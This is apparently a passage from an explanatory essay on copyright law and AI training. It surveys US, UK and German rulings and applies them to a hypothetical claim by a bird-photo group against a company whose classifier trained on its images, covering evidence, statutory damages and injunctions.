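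Opinions differ on how far the decision reaches. ROSS's search engine returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court took care to distinguish the case from generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' group, expects the reasoning to spread in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A bird classifier is closer to ROSS's search engine than to a chatbot, since it also learned from human-made examples to choose among existing answers.

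The next major ruling may come from Judge Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them, and library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation support them. The publishers argue that the companies copied works without a licence and produced competing products, and groups representing writers, actors and the music industry support them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million and reports that several briefs attack the market-dilution theory. Both sides have a point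 about the bird collection, because a classifier doesn't replace anyone's photograph but may deprive the group of a licence sale.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model is itself a copy. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the High Court in London accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy but ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that this was because the weights don't store the original pictures. One week later, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics a language model had memorised were copies inside the model. The facts differed, since OpenAI's model could return the lyrics in response to simple prompts. Getty received permission to appeal, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons'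 *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can't settle whether training in the UK would infringe. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge had it recorded in the court order that she had not decided this.

Getty did win a small part of its case because early versions of Stable Diffusion had reproduced its watermarks. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge found trade mark infringement in specific and quite limited instances. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) adds that these instances depended on the version of the model, how people accessed it and the type of watermark. The bird group couldn't make the same claim about a hidden pattern, because customers can't use a mark they can't see to identify where a product comes from.

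### A claim over the bird photographs

Suppose the group is at a US university and the company trained its classifier in California. Before release, the group should get the volunteers to grant it exclusive licences that cover machine learning, or at least write its own descriptions that qualify for copyright. It should also register its rights with the US Copyright Office. It needs a registration to sue, and it generally must have registered before the infringement began to claim statutory damages.

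The breach is the copying that the company did to train a commercial product. If an employee accepted the licence, the group can add a contract claim. If the company used a mirror, the group has only a copyright claim and must overcome the fair use defence. The group's case would be stronger if it sold commercial licences, because the company's free use would then replace a sale. Photographers have brought similar cases against the makers of image generators. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes one in which the photography company Evox alleges unauthorised training on at least 100,000 pictures of cars.

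To prove its case, the group would first test for a mark whose key and test it had registered before release. A positive result would support the complaint, and the court could then order the company to produce its files. Hashes and ordinary watermarks would identify the photographs in those files, and training logs would link them to the classifier. If the company had deleted the files before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, the group would have to rely on the classifier's behaviour.

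Statutory damages vary greatly with the number of works a court counts. US law treats a compilation as one work for this purpose, although some courts count its parts separately if they have economic value of their own.

| Claim | Statutory damages | Lowest total for 100,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $750 to $30,000 per work; up to $150,000 if wilful | $750 if they are one work; $75 million if each is a work |
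| Circumventing encryption | $200 to $2,500 per act | $200 if one act unlocked them all |
| Removing rights information | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | $2,500 if removal was one violation; $250 million if each photograph counts |

(The lower two rows apply only if the company broke encryption or deliberately stripped a watermark, and US law lets courts reduce the awards for an innocent violator.)

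The group could instead claim its actual losses and the company's profits from the infringement, but it would have to show how much of the classifier's revenue came from the photographs. An EU court would normally award the owner's losses or a reasonable licence fee, and that fee is hard to estimate for a collection that nobody has paid to use.

The group may care more about stopping the classifier than about money. A US court can forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies, which would include the company's copies of the photographs. It would include the classifier only if the weights count as a copy, and they probably don't if the network can name 200 species but can't reproduce any of the pictures. The company might therefore have to delete the dataset and pay damages but could keep selling the classifier.
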